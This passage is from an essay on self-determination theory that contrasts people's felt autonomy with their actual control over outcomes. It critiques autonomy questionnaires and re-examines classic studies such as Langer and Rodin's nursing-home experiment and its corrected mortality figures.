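# Felt autonomy and actual control in self-determination research

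## What self-determination studies measure, and what they leave out

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a psychological theory of motivation. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, psychologists at the University of Rochester, developed it from laboratory work on rewards that Deci began around 1970. Its central claim is that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, roughly the experience of what they do as their own; competence, the experience of being effective; and relatedness, the experience of closeness to people who matter to them. The theory predicts that people whose surroundings meet these needs will persist longer, learn more and feel better than others. A large body of research in schools, clinics, workplaces, sports clubs and prisons mostly supports this prediction.

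Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how they feel about what they are doing. They much less often record who made the decisions. This usually does little harm, because students whose teacher gives them a real say tend to feel that they have one. The omission matters when someone can make people feel autonomous while keeping control of the decision. A clever manager can do this, and the designer of an app or an AI assistant can do it to millions of people at once. Whether studies of SDT would detect the difference depends on what Deci and Ryan mean by autonomy and how the questionnaires are worded.

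### Autonomy as endorsement

Ryan and Deci (2006), in *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy*, distinguish autonomy from independence, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. In their sense, people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing and do it willingly. The opposite is heteronomy, in which a person acts under a pressure that feels foreign to them, whether it comes from a boss or from their own guilt. A person can therefore act autonomously while depending on others, or with only one option, if they endorse what they do. Having many options doesn't make a choice autonomous if the person chooses under pressure.

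Deci and Ryan (1987), in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, had already reserved the word "choice" for actions that a person starts and regulates autonomously, and had explained that they did not mean a decision among options. They also separated autonomy from perceived control over outcomes. A person can know which behaviour brings which result, be good at the behaviour, and still act under compulsion. One of their examples is a person with anorexia who abstains from food intentionally but feels they have to. Another is a patient who intentionally follows a therapist's suggestion, but does so out of deference. In Deci and Ryan's view, the patient's action becomes autonomous only once the patient grasps it as their own solution.

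This builds on a distinction that the psychologist Richard de Charms drew in 1968 between people who experience themselves as the "origin" of their acts and people who feel like "pawns". Origins perceive an internal locus of causality, meaning that their actions seem to start from themselves and not from an outside force. In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan, Deci and colleagues arrange motives along a continuum. Near the controlled end, just past reward and punishment, is introjected regulation, in which people push themselves with guilt, shame or the need to keep up their self-esteem. The locus of causality is still external here, even though the pressure is in the person's own head. Further along are motives in which the person accepts the value of an activity, then motives in which that value fits with the person's other beliefs, and at the far end interest in the activity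 itself.

A person can fully meet this definition by wholeheartedly endorsing something that was going to happen anyway, because the definition sets no condition on the result. Deci and Ryan intended this, and it has the advantage of explaining how a soldier, a nun or a patient with only one available treatment can act autonomously, which a definition based on options cannot easily do.

The theory's founders resist the idea that autonomy is only a feeling. Ryan and colleagues call it a form of functioning that shows up in physiology, the brain and behaviour as well as in experience. But they acknowledge that researchers have often assessed motives through self-reports, because the theory concerns the person's own perspective. Most studies therefore measure felt autonomy, using people's own reports that an action is willing, self-endorsed and self-initiated.

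### What the questionnaires ask

*The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the most widely used instruments, a set of 24 statements that people rate from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). Each need has eight statements, four about satisfaction and four about frustration. The developers cut the scale from 42 statements after testing it in Peru, China, Belgium and the United States.

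Agreement with the autonomy statement "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" doesn't show who drew up the options or whether they differed in any way that mattered. Another autonomy statement is "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want." If someone else shaped what a person wants, the person's decisions still reflect it, and the rating stays high. The frustration statement "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do" detects coercion only if the person notices it, so influence that doesn't feel like force leaves the rating unchanged.

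The wording varies slightly between versions. The English form for children includes the item "I feel free to choose which activities I do," and a Dutch form for adults with mild intellectual disability includes a statement that translates as "In my life I can do as I please." These items come closer to claims about control than the standard adult items do. Simplifying the language seems to have shifted the content from whether people endorse what they do toward how much latitude they have, though the subscale keeps the same name. The items still measure people's beliefs about their latitude, which can be wrong.

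The ratings on the adult form also concern a person's present life in general, not any particular decision. *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students*, a randomized trial, used the same 24 statements to cover the previous two weeks, and its investigators could combine all six subscales into one global score of need satisfaction. That is reasonable for a mindfulness trial, but if somebody had steered a participant on one important decision in those two weeks, the score would barely change, even if the participant had noticed.

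Questionnaires about a single task are more specific. The *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022) is a set of statements that participants rate after a laboratory activity, from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). Seven of the statements measure perceived choice, the sense of having had options to choose from. "I believe I had some choice about doing this activity" records a belief about whether the person could have declined. It cannot show whether that belief is correct, how the activity went, or who decided its content. "I did this activity because I wanted to" can be true of someone who had no alternative. Agreeing with "I felt like I had to do this" lowers the score of people under orders, as it should, but also that of a conscientious volunteer, and the statement misses every constraint that the participant did not run into.

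The seven statements mix two things, whether the person had an alternative and whether she was willing. Suppose a participant could not have refused a task but was delighted to do it. She rates "some choice" at 1. She gives a 7, the top rating, to the statements that the task was not her own choice and that she didn't really have a choice, and the researcher reverses each 7 to a 1. She gives a 4 to the feeling that she had to do it. She gives a 7 to having done it because she wanted to, and a 1 to having done it because she had no choice and to having done it because she had to. The researcher reverses those last two ratings to 7s. Her average is exactly 4, the same as that of an indifferent participant who marks "somewhat true" for everything. She is autonomous on SDT's own definition, but her score doesn't distinguish her from the indifferent participant.

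A third type of instrument assesses whoever is in charge of a person, rather than the person. SDT researchers use "autonomy support" for conduct by a teacher, doctor, manager or system that they expect to raise autonomy, such as offering choice and avoiding pressure. *Perceived Autonomy Support* (2022) contains the Learning Climate Questionnaire, in which students rate an instructor on 15 statements from 1 to 7. One statement is "I feel that my instructor provides me choices and options", but the options could concern the topic of an essay or only the colour of its folder. A student could also agree that "My instructor listens to how I would like to do things" even if the instructor never does anything differently as a result. Another statement is that the instructor tries to understand how the student sees things before suggesting a new way to do them. The instructor would earn the same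 mark whether the aim was to teach the student or to talk her round.

Only one of the 15 statements is about options. The others cover things such as trust, acceptance, clear goals, encouragement and careful answers. If an instructor offers no choices but is otherwise kind and attentive, students might rate the statement about options 1 and every other statement 7. The average would be 6.6 out of 7, or 6.0 on the six-item short form. A high score is therefore weak evidence that students decided anything, though such an instructor may well be very good, and SDT's broad conception of support allows for that.

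Despite these limits, the scales measure an experience that matters. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues report that, in all four countries where the developers tested the scale, need satisfaction was associated mainly with vitality and satisfaction with life, and need frustration with depressive symptoms. The pattern held even for people who said they did not much care about having these needs met, which supports calling them needs. But the scales were not built to distinguish between two people who feel equally free when only one of them is in control.

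### Observers and persistence

Some of the evidence comes from observers rather than from people's ratings of their own experience. In a 2004 study by the educational psychologist Johnmarshall Reeve and colleagues, trained raters watched 20 high-school teachers at work and scored how far each supported students' autonomy. The raters also scored the students, partly on how often they tried to influence the lesson. Ryan and colleagues describe a study by Laurin and Joussemet in which observed autonomy support from parents when a child was two predicted an increase in the child's willing compliance a year and a half later, while observed controlling behaviour predicted a decline.

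Observation avoids one serious weakness of questionnaires, which is that a happy student may rate everything about a class generously. But it still records only conduct. A rater can see a teacher ask for suggestions and can count them, but can't tell whether they changed the lesson without knowing what the teacher had otherwise planned. Similarly, willing compliance is important in raising a toddler, but a toddler who complies willingly is still following the parent's rule.

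The other exception, the "free-choice period", is older than most of the questionnaires. After participants have worked on a task such as a puzzle, the experimenter leaves them alone with it and some other ways to pass the time, and records whether they return to the task. Their persistence serves as a behavioural measure of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. This measure agrees only moderately with self-report. Deci and Ryan cite correlations of .42 with reported interest and .44 with reported enjoyment. The developers of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI) put the typical correlation between behaviour and self-reports of effort or interest at around .4. At that level, the two measures share about a sixth of their variance.

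Persistence is also not enough on its own to show intrinsic motivation. Ryan, Koestner and Deci found in 1991 that participants whose self-esteem was at stake kept working through the free-choice period because they felt pressed to, and that their persistence was unrelated to how interesting they said the task was. The inventory's developers sensibly concluded that researchers should trust a finding about intrinsic motivation when behaviour and self-report correlate. This rule helps researchers avoid mistaking persistence without enjoyment for intrinsic motivation, but it would not reveal that someone else had set things up so that a person both enjoys the task and keeps at it, because the two measures would agree.

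### Which feelings indicate self-determination

Many experiments on intrinsic motivation did not measure autonomy, even as a feeling. Reeve, Nix and Hamm (2003), in *Testing Models of the Experience of Self-Determination*, found that only 16 of more than 300 such experiments had measured perceived self-determination. In the rest, researchers changed some circumstance, such as a reward or a deadline, and measured interest or persistence afterwards. They inferred from the theory that the change had its effect by altering autonomy. That inference may well have been correct, but these experiments did not test it.

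Reeve, Nix and Hamm asked which of three experiences indicate self-determination: an internal locus of causality, volition (in SDT, unpressured willingness to do what one is doing) and perceived choice (the sense of having had options). The first two were valid indicators, but perceived choice was not. This is unexpected given how often SDT refers to choice, though it fits well with the definition of autonomy as endorsement, which does not depend on having options.

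Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010) give some reason not to dismiss perceived choice. They surveyed students about their teachers and their own motivation for schoolwork. Students who felt that their teachers supported their autonomy were more intrinsically motivated, and how much choice students thought they were getting could fully account for that relationship.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Reeve, Nix and Hamm asked whether the sense of having options is a sign of self-determination. Patall and colleagues asked whether it goes along with motivation, which it could do without being part of autonomy. Also, the same students supplied every rating in Patall and colleagues' survey, and a student who likes schoolwork may be more likely to notice or remember the choices in it. On balance, the 2003 finding is more important here, because it means that an experimenter or designer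 who gets people to report more options has not thereby shown any gain in autonomy by SDT's standard. Both studies measured perceptions, though, and neither set of ratings could show how much the students' choices altered their education.

### Two questions about the outcome

To describe what the scales leave out, we need terms for what happens, as opposed to how it feels. Two questions provide most of those terms.

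Actual control is the degree to which the outcome would change if the person's wishes changed. Steering means arranging a choice so that the outcome follows the aim of the arranger, who is whoever sets up the situation, such as a teacher, employer or designer. Steering is present if a change in the arranger's aim alone would change the outcome, and its size is how far outcomes move when only the arrangement changes.

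A person can have a lot of control over a choice that someone else also steers strongly. In a museum, for example, arrows on the floor might lead visitors through the Dutch rooms first. A visitor who came for the Egyptian collection can ignore the arrows and walk straight there, so she has a lot of control over where she starts. But most visitors have no strong preference and follow the arrows. If 70% of visitors start in the Dutch rooms when the arrows point that way and 30% do when the arrows are reversed, the curator is steering by 40 percentage points.

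To state the difference between control and steering exactly, we can write *Y*(*w*, *a*) for the outcome when the person wants *w* and the arranger has set things up with aim *a*. Control compares *Y*(*w*, *a*) with *Y*(*w′*, *a*), where the wish changes and the arrangement stays the same. Steering compares outcomes under different aims, and the wish must be allowed to change with the aim because an arrangement may work by changing what people want. If *W*(*a*) is the wish the person ends up with under aim *a*, steering compares *Y*(*W*(*a*), *a*) with *Y*(*W*(*a′*), *a′*). When an arranger works entirely on the wish, the person has full control, since they get what they want and would have got something else had they wanted it, but the outcome still follows the arranger's aim.

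Steering is much easier to measure than control. To measure steering, an experimenter assigns people at random to different arrangements and compares what they end up with. Nobody can assign wishes at random, so studies of control need other methods. One is to let some participants make a decision and pair, or "yoke", each with a partner who receives whatever the first one picked. Deci and Ryan describe an early experiment of this type, in which Zuckerman and colleagues let college students choose which puzzles to work on and how much time to give to each. Students in a yoked comparison group had no such choice. In a later free period, the students who had chosen were more intrinsically motivated. Yoking gives both groups the same puzzles, so the groups differ in whether a student's own wishes affected which puzzles he got. A partner might by luck have got the puzzles he would have picked,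 but he still had no control, because he would have got the same puzzles if he had wanted different ones.

In a more recent method, experimenters ask participants what they prefer before assigning a task. Waterschoot, Vansteenkiste and Soenens (2019) had 126 elementary-school children, on average almost eleven years old, say which of three painting activities they preferred. The teacher then told half of them that they could do the activity they had picked and the other half that they must do one they had not picked. The experimenters thus varied actual control, and did so openly. But a child in the second group might well have been given a different activity if she had asked for a different one, because the rule was to withhold whatever she asked for. Her choice could affect the outcome without getting her what she wanted, so control has to mean that the outcome moves toward what the person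 wants.

Experiments like these show that SDT researchers can study control when they set out to. But the child or student is fully aware of the control being varied, so felt autonomy and actual control rise and fall together by design, and any benefit could come from either.

### Four combinations

Felt autonomy and actual control can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | High actual control | Low actual control |
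|---|---|---|
| **High felt autonomy** | A child asks for a painting activity, gets it and is glad | A man stays happily in a room, unaware that somebody has locked the door |
| **Low felt autonomy** | A participant could refuse an instruction, and obeys it feeling pressed | A child has to do the activity she did not want, and minds |

The man in the locked room comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Somebody carries him there in his sleep, and he wakes to find himself with a person he has been longing to talk to. Locke concluded that he stays voluntarily but is not free to leave. At least until he tries the door, he has full autonomy by SDT's definition and would circle 5 for every satisfaction item on the form.

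Ryan and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an experiment by Legate and colleagues, who told participants to exclude another person from a simple ball-tossing game. Most complied, but they experienced their compliance as non-autonomous, and it distressed them. Yet they could have thrown the ball to the excluded player if they had decided to. Deci and Ryan's deferential patient is another example. SDT is separate from theories of perceived control because of cases like these, in which people have control over what they do but don't feel autonomous.

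SDT has good arguments for looking at more than control. It has paid less attention to Locke's case, in which a person feels autonomous but lacks control, and an interested party may have produced that feeling. Steering complicates the table further because it can occur in any box, including the top left, where a person who is content and in control may be exactly where someone else wanted them.

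### Is the feeling an illusion?

Some psychologists have gone further and argued that the sense of acting from one's own will is a kind of illusion. The best-known experiment is by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999). A participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a cursor over a picture of small objects, stopping from time to time. When the confederate forced a stop on an object whose name the participant had just heard through headphones, the participant tended to report having intended to stop there.

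Ryan and Deci (2006) reply that most such demonstrations concern control over outcomes. They can accept that people misjudge whether they caused the cursor to stop, or whether their conduct brought about some result, because autonomy in their sense is not about causing results. They also grant that something outside awareness may prompt an action. Autonomy depends on whether the person can consider the suggested action and endorse or reject it. For example, if a smell from a bakery makes someone think of eating a pastry, eating it can still be autonomous if they are able to consider the idea and they endorse it.

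This is a good answer to the sceptics. Every action has prior influences, and a standard that required otherwise would leave no one autonomous. But the answer makes the theory depend on the person's reflective endorsement of the action, which a quick rating after a task may miss. A participant can truthfully mark "I did this activity because I wanted to" without having considered the matter. The capacity to reject a prompt is even harder to detect from a rating, because a person who had the capacity but never used it could give the same answers as a person who lacked it.

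The reply is also in tension with one of the indicators that remained in 2003, an internal locus of causality, which is the perception that an action started from oneself. Wegner and Wheatley showed that this sort of perception is fallible, and Ryan and Deci effectively admit this in their concession about hidden prompts. Ryan and colleagues nevertheless follow de Charms in holding that people can directly sense when they are the origins of their actions. Perhaps people usually can, but when somebody else has an interest in their sensing it, one would want a second source of information.

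A better test of endorsement would be to tell people what prompted their choice and ask again. Someone who buys a pastry, learns that the bakery pumps the smell into the street, and still thinks the purchase was a good idea has endorsed it in a way that their first, uninformed answer could not establish. They could still object to the pumping. Need-satisfaction items about what one "really" wants may lead to a little of this reflection, but they concern a person's whole life and provide no new information.

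### A standard that is not about feeling

Whether someone has respected a person is a further question, and Immanuel Kant gave the most influential answer to it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he holds that we must treat people never merely as means but always also as ends, as beings who set their own purposes. His example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he will not. The lender cannot share the borrower's end, because the plan works only if he does not know about it. Kant's interpreters disagree about what sharing an end requires, including whether a person must actually agree or only be in a position to. On any reading, the lender's state of mind at the time does not settle whether he was respected. The borrower has used him even if he hands over the money gladly, feels that the decision was entirely his, and dies before the debt falls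 due.

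## An exercise class and a nursing home: changing what people believe about their choices

The most direct way to separate felt autonomy from actual control is to change what people believe about a choice without changing the choice itself. Psychologists in the 1970s expected belief alone to have a large effect. In *Control*, a review from that decade, Perlmuter and Monty concluded from experiments on humans and animals that the mere illusion of control significantly improves performance.

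Three field experiments from around that time tested the idea in a health club, a nursing home and a retirement home. Only the health-club experiment kept the real arrangements the same for everyone, and the way it did so limits what we can conclude from it. Even so, people often cite the three together as evidence that a sense of control is good for you.

### The health club

Thompson and Wankel (1980), in *The Effects of Perceived Activity Choice upon Frequency of Exercise Behavior*, studied 36 women who had joined a private health club. Each woman first said which activities she preferred. The experimenters then randomly divided the women into two groups. They told one group that their exercise programme followed their preferences, and told the other that they would follow a standard programme instead. In fact, both groups' programmes followed the women's preferences.

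The women who believed they had shaped their programme attended more often over the next six weeks and expressed a stronger intention to continue. In a University of Alberta master's thesis, *The Effect of Choice of Activity Group on Exercise Adherence*, Scime (2006) cites both results as evidence that perceived choice helps people stick with exercise.

The two groups had the same actual control, but the misled women, unlike the others, didn't know they had it. A woman who had listed different activities would have got a different programme, whichever story she heard. This makes the experiment unusually clean, but it also means that nobody in it had high felt autonomy and low actual control. So the experiment can show that people exercise less when someone hides their influence from them, but not that a false assurance of influence would work as well as a true one. A woman told that a programme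 follows her preferences may well stop believing it after an hour of exercises she dislikes.

The study also had no group that was told nothing about whether its preferences had been used. The misled women had just told the club what they liked, and then heard that their answers had made no difference. The assurance may have encouraged one group, or the apparent snub may have annoyed the other. The two stories also differed in more than choice, because most people would expect a programme designed around them to be better than a standard one, and might go more often for that reason. Thompson and Wankel's main outcomes, attendance and intention, can't separate these explanations. It is reasonable to think the assurance worked by raising felt autonomy, but that is an assumption.

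A later laboratory experiment came closer to the missing case. Some participants chose from two or five programmes for an exercise bike, while others had no choice. The programmes only appeared to differ, and everyone rode the same one for ten minutes. Choosing improved people's experience of the ride, their attitudes to physical activity and their intentions to exercise, but only if they had used an exercise bike before. So a choice between identical programmes can affect some people, at least over ten minutes. It is harder to say what would happen over six weeks, when riders might find out that the programmes were the same.

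Scime's own trial tested a real choice among 240 adults aged 25 to 65 over 16 weeks. The choice group picked either walking or a fitness centre, and Scime assigned the rest to one or the other at random. The people who chose stuck to their exercise better. The thesis reports the difference as significant at the .05 level, but the published statistic (*F* = 3.79) corresponds to a probability of about .053, and choice accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in adherence. Scime also measured autonomy with a questionnaire, and it was one of several ratings that helped predict either intentions or adherence.

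This is a reason to be careful with the health-club result. In a simple comparison of two groups totalling 36 people, a difference has to account for about 11% of the variation to reach significance. It would be surprising if hearing a different story about the same programme had several times the effect of actually choosing one. The comparison with Scime's study is imperfect, because some of its no-choice participants will have been given the activity they wanted by chance. But small experiments that find significant effects, as the health-club one did, tend to overestimate them.

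### Two floors of a nursing home

The nursing-home experiment is much more famous. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, psychologists then at Yale, suspected that residents of institutions become debilitated partly because they have almost nothing to decide, and that the decline might be reversible. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their test of this idea.

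The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* summarises the design. The researchers picked two floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, because their residents had similar characteristics, and randomly assigned each floor a treatment. The home's administrator then called a meeting on each floor. The talk was about the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for the residents on the second. Both floors received plants and could see a film the home was showing on two nights the following week.

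| | Fourth floor | Second floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Rooms** | The administrator told residents to decide how to arrange them, with help from staff if they wanted furniture moved | The administrator said that the staff had tried to make the rooms nice |
| **Visiting** | Residents should decide whom to see and where | Residents had permission to visit other floors and use the lounge |
| **Plant** | Residents chose whether to have one and which one, and looked after it | A nurse handed each resident a plant, and nurses watered it |
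| **Film** | Residents chose whether to go, and on which night | Staff would tell residents which night was theirs |

Popular accounts tend to blur the difference between the top and bottom halves of this table. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), a profile of Langer, describes the experiment as giving residents control over decisions such as where to meet guests and what activities to do. *Flipping Patients and Frames*, an article on relational medicine, similarly mentions decisions about furniture. But residents on the second floor could also meet a friend in the lounge. For visiting, the talks mostly described the same freedom in different words, as a decision on one floor and a permission on the other. The clear differences in actual control were over the plant and the film.

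These freedoms were small but real, and they came with the talk. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* states that the researchers added the choices and the plant to bolster the message. The experiment therefore tested a package, and it can't show what effect the talk or the plant would have had without the other.

Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents did better on most of the researchers' measures. Nurses' ratings implied that 93% of them had improved overall, while 71% of the second-floor residents had become more debilitated. More of the fourth-floor residents went to the film. Ten residents from the fourth floor and one from the second entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. Average happiness on an eight-step scale rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The World Database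 of Happiness lists the difference between these changes as significant at the .05 level, though only 45 residents, about half of those on the two floors, supplied the data.

It is less clear whether residents of the fourth floor felt more autonomous. Langer and Rodin asked residents how much control they had, but a fifth of them said they did not understand what the researchers meant by control, and the answers did not differ between the floors. The experiment therefore failed to detect the feeling that supposedly caused its other effects. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports a later, smaller experiment in which 14 residents received a similar message along with actual opportunities to exercise control, and another 14 received a message about the home's commitment to caring for them. The residents' own reports confirmed that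 the treatment had increased felt control, but because the opportunities were real, actual control increased as well.

SDT also gives some reason to doubt that the administrator's talk purely supported autonomy. The administrator repeatedly told residents what they *should* be deciding. A resident who rearranges her room out of guilt, because the administrator thinks she ought to, is not acting autonomously, though she may still become more active. Langer and Rodin were studying responsibility and control, not autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, and it was mostly later readers who treated these as the same.

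### Other explanations for the difference

Extra attention is a fairly weak explanation for the results here, though it is a common concern in studies like this because lonely people may become livelier when anyone takes an interest in them. Residents on both floors had a meeting with the same administrator and got a plant. If anything, the second floor had more contact with staff, since nurses came in to water the plants. Attention could still have differed later if residents who started asking for things got more conversation from the staff.

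The small freedoms are a stronger candidate. A resident who chooses which night to see a film is more likely to be free and awake for it than one whose night the staff choose, so the difference in film attendance may have nothing to do with how residents felt. Looking after a plant is also physical activity. In McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, Tim Mullaney reports that the clinical psychologist James Coyne, a severe critic of the study, thinks changes in health-related behaviour could explain why residents do better with plants or pets. Mullaney agreed about the exercise but thought companionship mattered too.

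The second-floor talk may also have done harm. Residents there got worse on average after the administrator told them, in effect, to leave things to the staff, and the study had no floor without a talk for comparison. Banziger and Roush included a control group in a later experiment with 40 residents of a home in Ohio, which the World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes. One group heard a message about making their own decisions, another heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and the third was the control. However, the first group also took charge of a bird feeder at the window, with instructions to tell the staff when the food ran low, so the message about responsibility again came with an actual responsibility.

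In *Hotels and houseplants*, a critical article in *The Skeptic*, Hall points out that the researchers assigned whole floors to a treatment, not individual residents. They sensibly wanted to stop neighbours from comparing what they had been told. But one floor might have had better nurses, more sunshine or windows that opened. Hall also suggests that fitter people may live higher up because they can manage the stairs. That fits the direction of the result, since the floor that did better was the fourth, and its residents were slightly happier before the talks. However, the researchers had chosen the floors for their similarity, and comparing changes over time removes any difference that stays constant. It does not remove a difference in how quickly residents were declining, or the effect of anything that happened on only one floor during those three weeks.

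The nurses' ratings, which produced the most dramatic numbers, deserve particular caution. Langer and Rodin tried to keep the raters unaware of the treatments, but nurses on the second floor almost certainly noticed that they were watering all the plants.

### The deaths and the correction

Rodin and Langer returned 18 months later and reported in 1977 that 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents (15%) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%). They gave the difference a *z*-score of 3.14, meaning that it was more than three standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand tries. This finding made the study famous because it seemed to show that a houseplant and an encouraging talk could halve the death rate.

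The figure was wrong, and a year later the journal printed a correction, which Hall quotes, changing the *z*-score from 3.14 to 1.73. According to the correction, the result is "only marginally significant" and should be interpreted more cautiously. Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto who looked up the original notice, gives the new value as 1.74, with a probability of .0818, and doubts that the journal would have published such a result. Green also ran the more common chi-square test on the numbers of deaths and got 2.84, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the .05 level.

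The data are too imprecise to show either that the intervention reduced mortality or, as Hall concludes, that it had no true effect. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of the second floor to about 32 in favour of the fourth. That range includes a slight harm, no effect, and a very large benefit.

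Even the corrected figure probably overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if each of the 91 residents had been assigned separately. People on the same floor share nurses, infections and routines, so their deaths are not independent. If only 2% of the variation in mortality lies between floors, then with about 45 people on each floor, the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the *z*-score drops from 1.73 to about 1.3. Nobody can estimate the real percentage from one floor per treatment, but it is unlikely to be zero. *Mortality in nursing home residents*, which followed 690 residents for three years, found higher mortality on wards with more residents, as well as among people who were older, more dependent or had more severe dementia. Langer and Rodin's floors could easily have differed a little in these ways despite the effort to match them.

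The mistake has spread much further than the correction. Mullaney reports Coyne's count that 848 scholarly works had cited the plant study and only six had cited the correction. Harvard Magazine repeated the mortality claim in 2010 without mentioning the correction. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a paper on the social causes of decline in old age, still calls Langer and Rodin's work a classic demonstration of health benefits. Citing the study as evidence about survival is not defensible. The correction doesn't affect the results from the first three weeks, so it is still defensible to cite the study for residents' mood and activity, with the reservations above.

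### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz published another experiment in 1976, *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, which controlled much better for the attention residents received. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home, as individuals, to four groups. College students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group decided how often their visitor came and how long the visits lasted. Residents in the second knew in advance when the visitor would come and for how long, but had no say in it. The third group's visitors came unannounced. The fourth group had no visits. Schulz matched the frequency and length of visits across the three visited groups, so that none got more company than the others.

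By the end, the first two groups did better than the other two on measures of health, activity and morale, but did not differ reliably from each other. Schulz argued that control over an event also makes it predictable, and that predictability was enough to explain the benefit. Residents who knew when a visitor was coming could look forward to the visit, whether or not they had chosen the day.

This complicates the nursing-home result too. The second-floor residents in Hamden couldn't choose the film night, and they had to wait for the staff to tell them which night it would be. Posting the schedule in advance would have given them something to look forward to without giving them any control. Schulz's main outcomes concerned well-being, so we can only infer felt autonomy from his experiment, as from the other two. The inference is harder here because residents who had no say over the visits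 did about as well as those who had a say.

The students then stopped coming. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa traced the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment ended, and published the results in 1978 as *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*. They found no lasting benefit. The two groups that had improved had since declined steeply in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed stable.

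The first two groups both declined after losing a pleasant event they could count on, but only the first had also lost control over the visits. The evidence therefore doesn't show that giving people a sense of control and then taking it away is worse than never giving it. Losing the visitor can't be the whole explanation either, because the third group also lost its visitors and stayed stable, though perhaps it had gained too little from them to miss them much. Chance could also account for a good deal, since each group started with only about ten people and deaths reduced the numbers over the next three and a half years. Groups that happened to be doing unusually well when the visits ended would tend to slip back anyway.

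Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the difference came from how residents explained their improvement to themselves. A person whose good spirits depend on a student's visits has reason to expect them to end when the visits do. Langer and Rodin's fourth-floor residents, in contrast, were told that they were capable of running their own lives, and their plants stayed when the researchers left. This might explain why one intervention's benefits seemed to last and the other's didn't. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing two small experiments in different homes, and the correction had cast doubt on one of the differences to be explained, the difference in mortality.

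The practical warning is better supported than the theory. The residents who later declined were the ones the experiment had helped by making one part of their week dependable. Nobody deceived them about the visits, which they really could control or predict while the visits lasted. If such an arrangement can end badly, anyone who temporarily raises a frail person's sense of control should plan for what happens afterwards. To test whether losing control is itself harmful, an experimenter would have to let residents schedule the visits for a while, then continue the visits at the same times without letting residents choose them.

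## Small choices that leave the important decision to someone else

People can have real control over something that hardly matters. Teachers, trainers and designers often let people choose a detail, such as the name of a character in a lesson or the music for an exercise class, while keeping the activity's content and goal as planned. Whether these people have actual control depends on the outcome in question. Students who name the character would have got a different name if they had wanted one, but not a different lesson.

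### Naming the player in a maths game

In 1996 the psychologists Diana Cordova and Mark Lepper published an experiment with elementary-school children who used a computer program to learn the order of operations, the rule that makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 14 and not 20. One group practised the arithmetic without a story. Four other groups did the same arithmetic inside a fantasy game. Two of them played a standard version, and two played one personalized with details about each child. One of the two groups playing each version could also make choices.

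Those children made five decisions, all about the fantasy, such as picking the icon that represented them on the screen and naming themselves and their opponents. They had four options for two of the decisions and could make up anything they liked for the rest. The other children had icons and names too, but believed that the computer had assigned them at random. None of the choices affected the arithmetic, so a child who would rather have learned about fractions would still have spent the session on the order of operations.

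Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, calculated the effects of choice among the 56 children who played the game as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The children who made choices enjoyed the game more (*d* = 0.76 on one measure and 0.93 on another) and were more willing to play again (0.79). These effects are large, given that the children chose only a few names and icons. They also did better on a later test of what they had learned (0.41). Cordova and Lepper described the gain in learning as dramatic, but it is less certain than the effect on enjoyment, because with about 28 children in each group, a simple comparison gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9.

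It is less clear that the children enjoyed the deciding itself. Patall and her co-authors could not tell whether Cordova and Lepper had yoked the groups, so that both got the same icons and names. If they hadn't, the choosers may have ended up with icons they liked better. Personalising the game also raised motivation and learning, and it didn't require the children to decide anything. Perhaps children like a game that includes something about them, and choosing a name is only one way to provide that.

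### Which choices motivate people most

The effect sizes come from a meta-analysis that Patall completed two years before her survey of students. It pooled the results of 41 studies from 1974 to 2004, with 46 separate samples of children and adults in the United States and Canada. Overall, having a choice raised intrinsic motivation by 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the average person with a choice above about 64% of people without one.

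That figure is probably somewhat too high. The effect was 0.46 in published reports and 0.26 in unpublished ones, and the overall estimate fell to between 0.21 and 0.24 when Patall and colleagues adjusted for studies that might be missing. Most of the experiments lasted only one session. In five samples where the experimenters offered a separate reward for doing the task, choice had no effect (−0.02), so the average may not apply to paid work.

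Patall and colleagues then sorted the experiments by what people chose. They counted a choice as instructionally irrelevant if it could not change how well the task worked as a way of learning.

| What people chose | Example | Samples | Effect on intrinsic motivation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activity | An essay or a crossword | 11 | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.35) |
| A version of one activity | The topic of some anagrams | 8 | 0.26 (0.06 to 0.46) |
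| Something relevant to the learning | Which colour words to learn in a foreign language | 9 | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.51) |
| Something irrelevant to the learning | The player's name in a maths game | 8 | 0.61 (0.29 to 0.94) |
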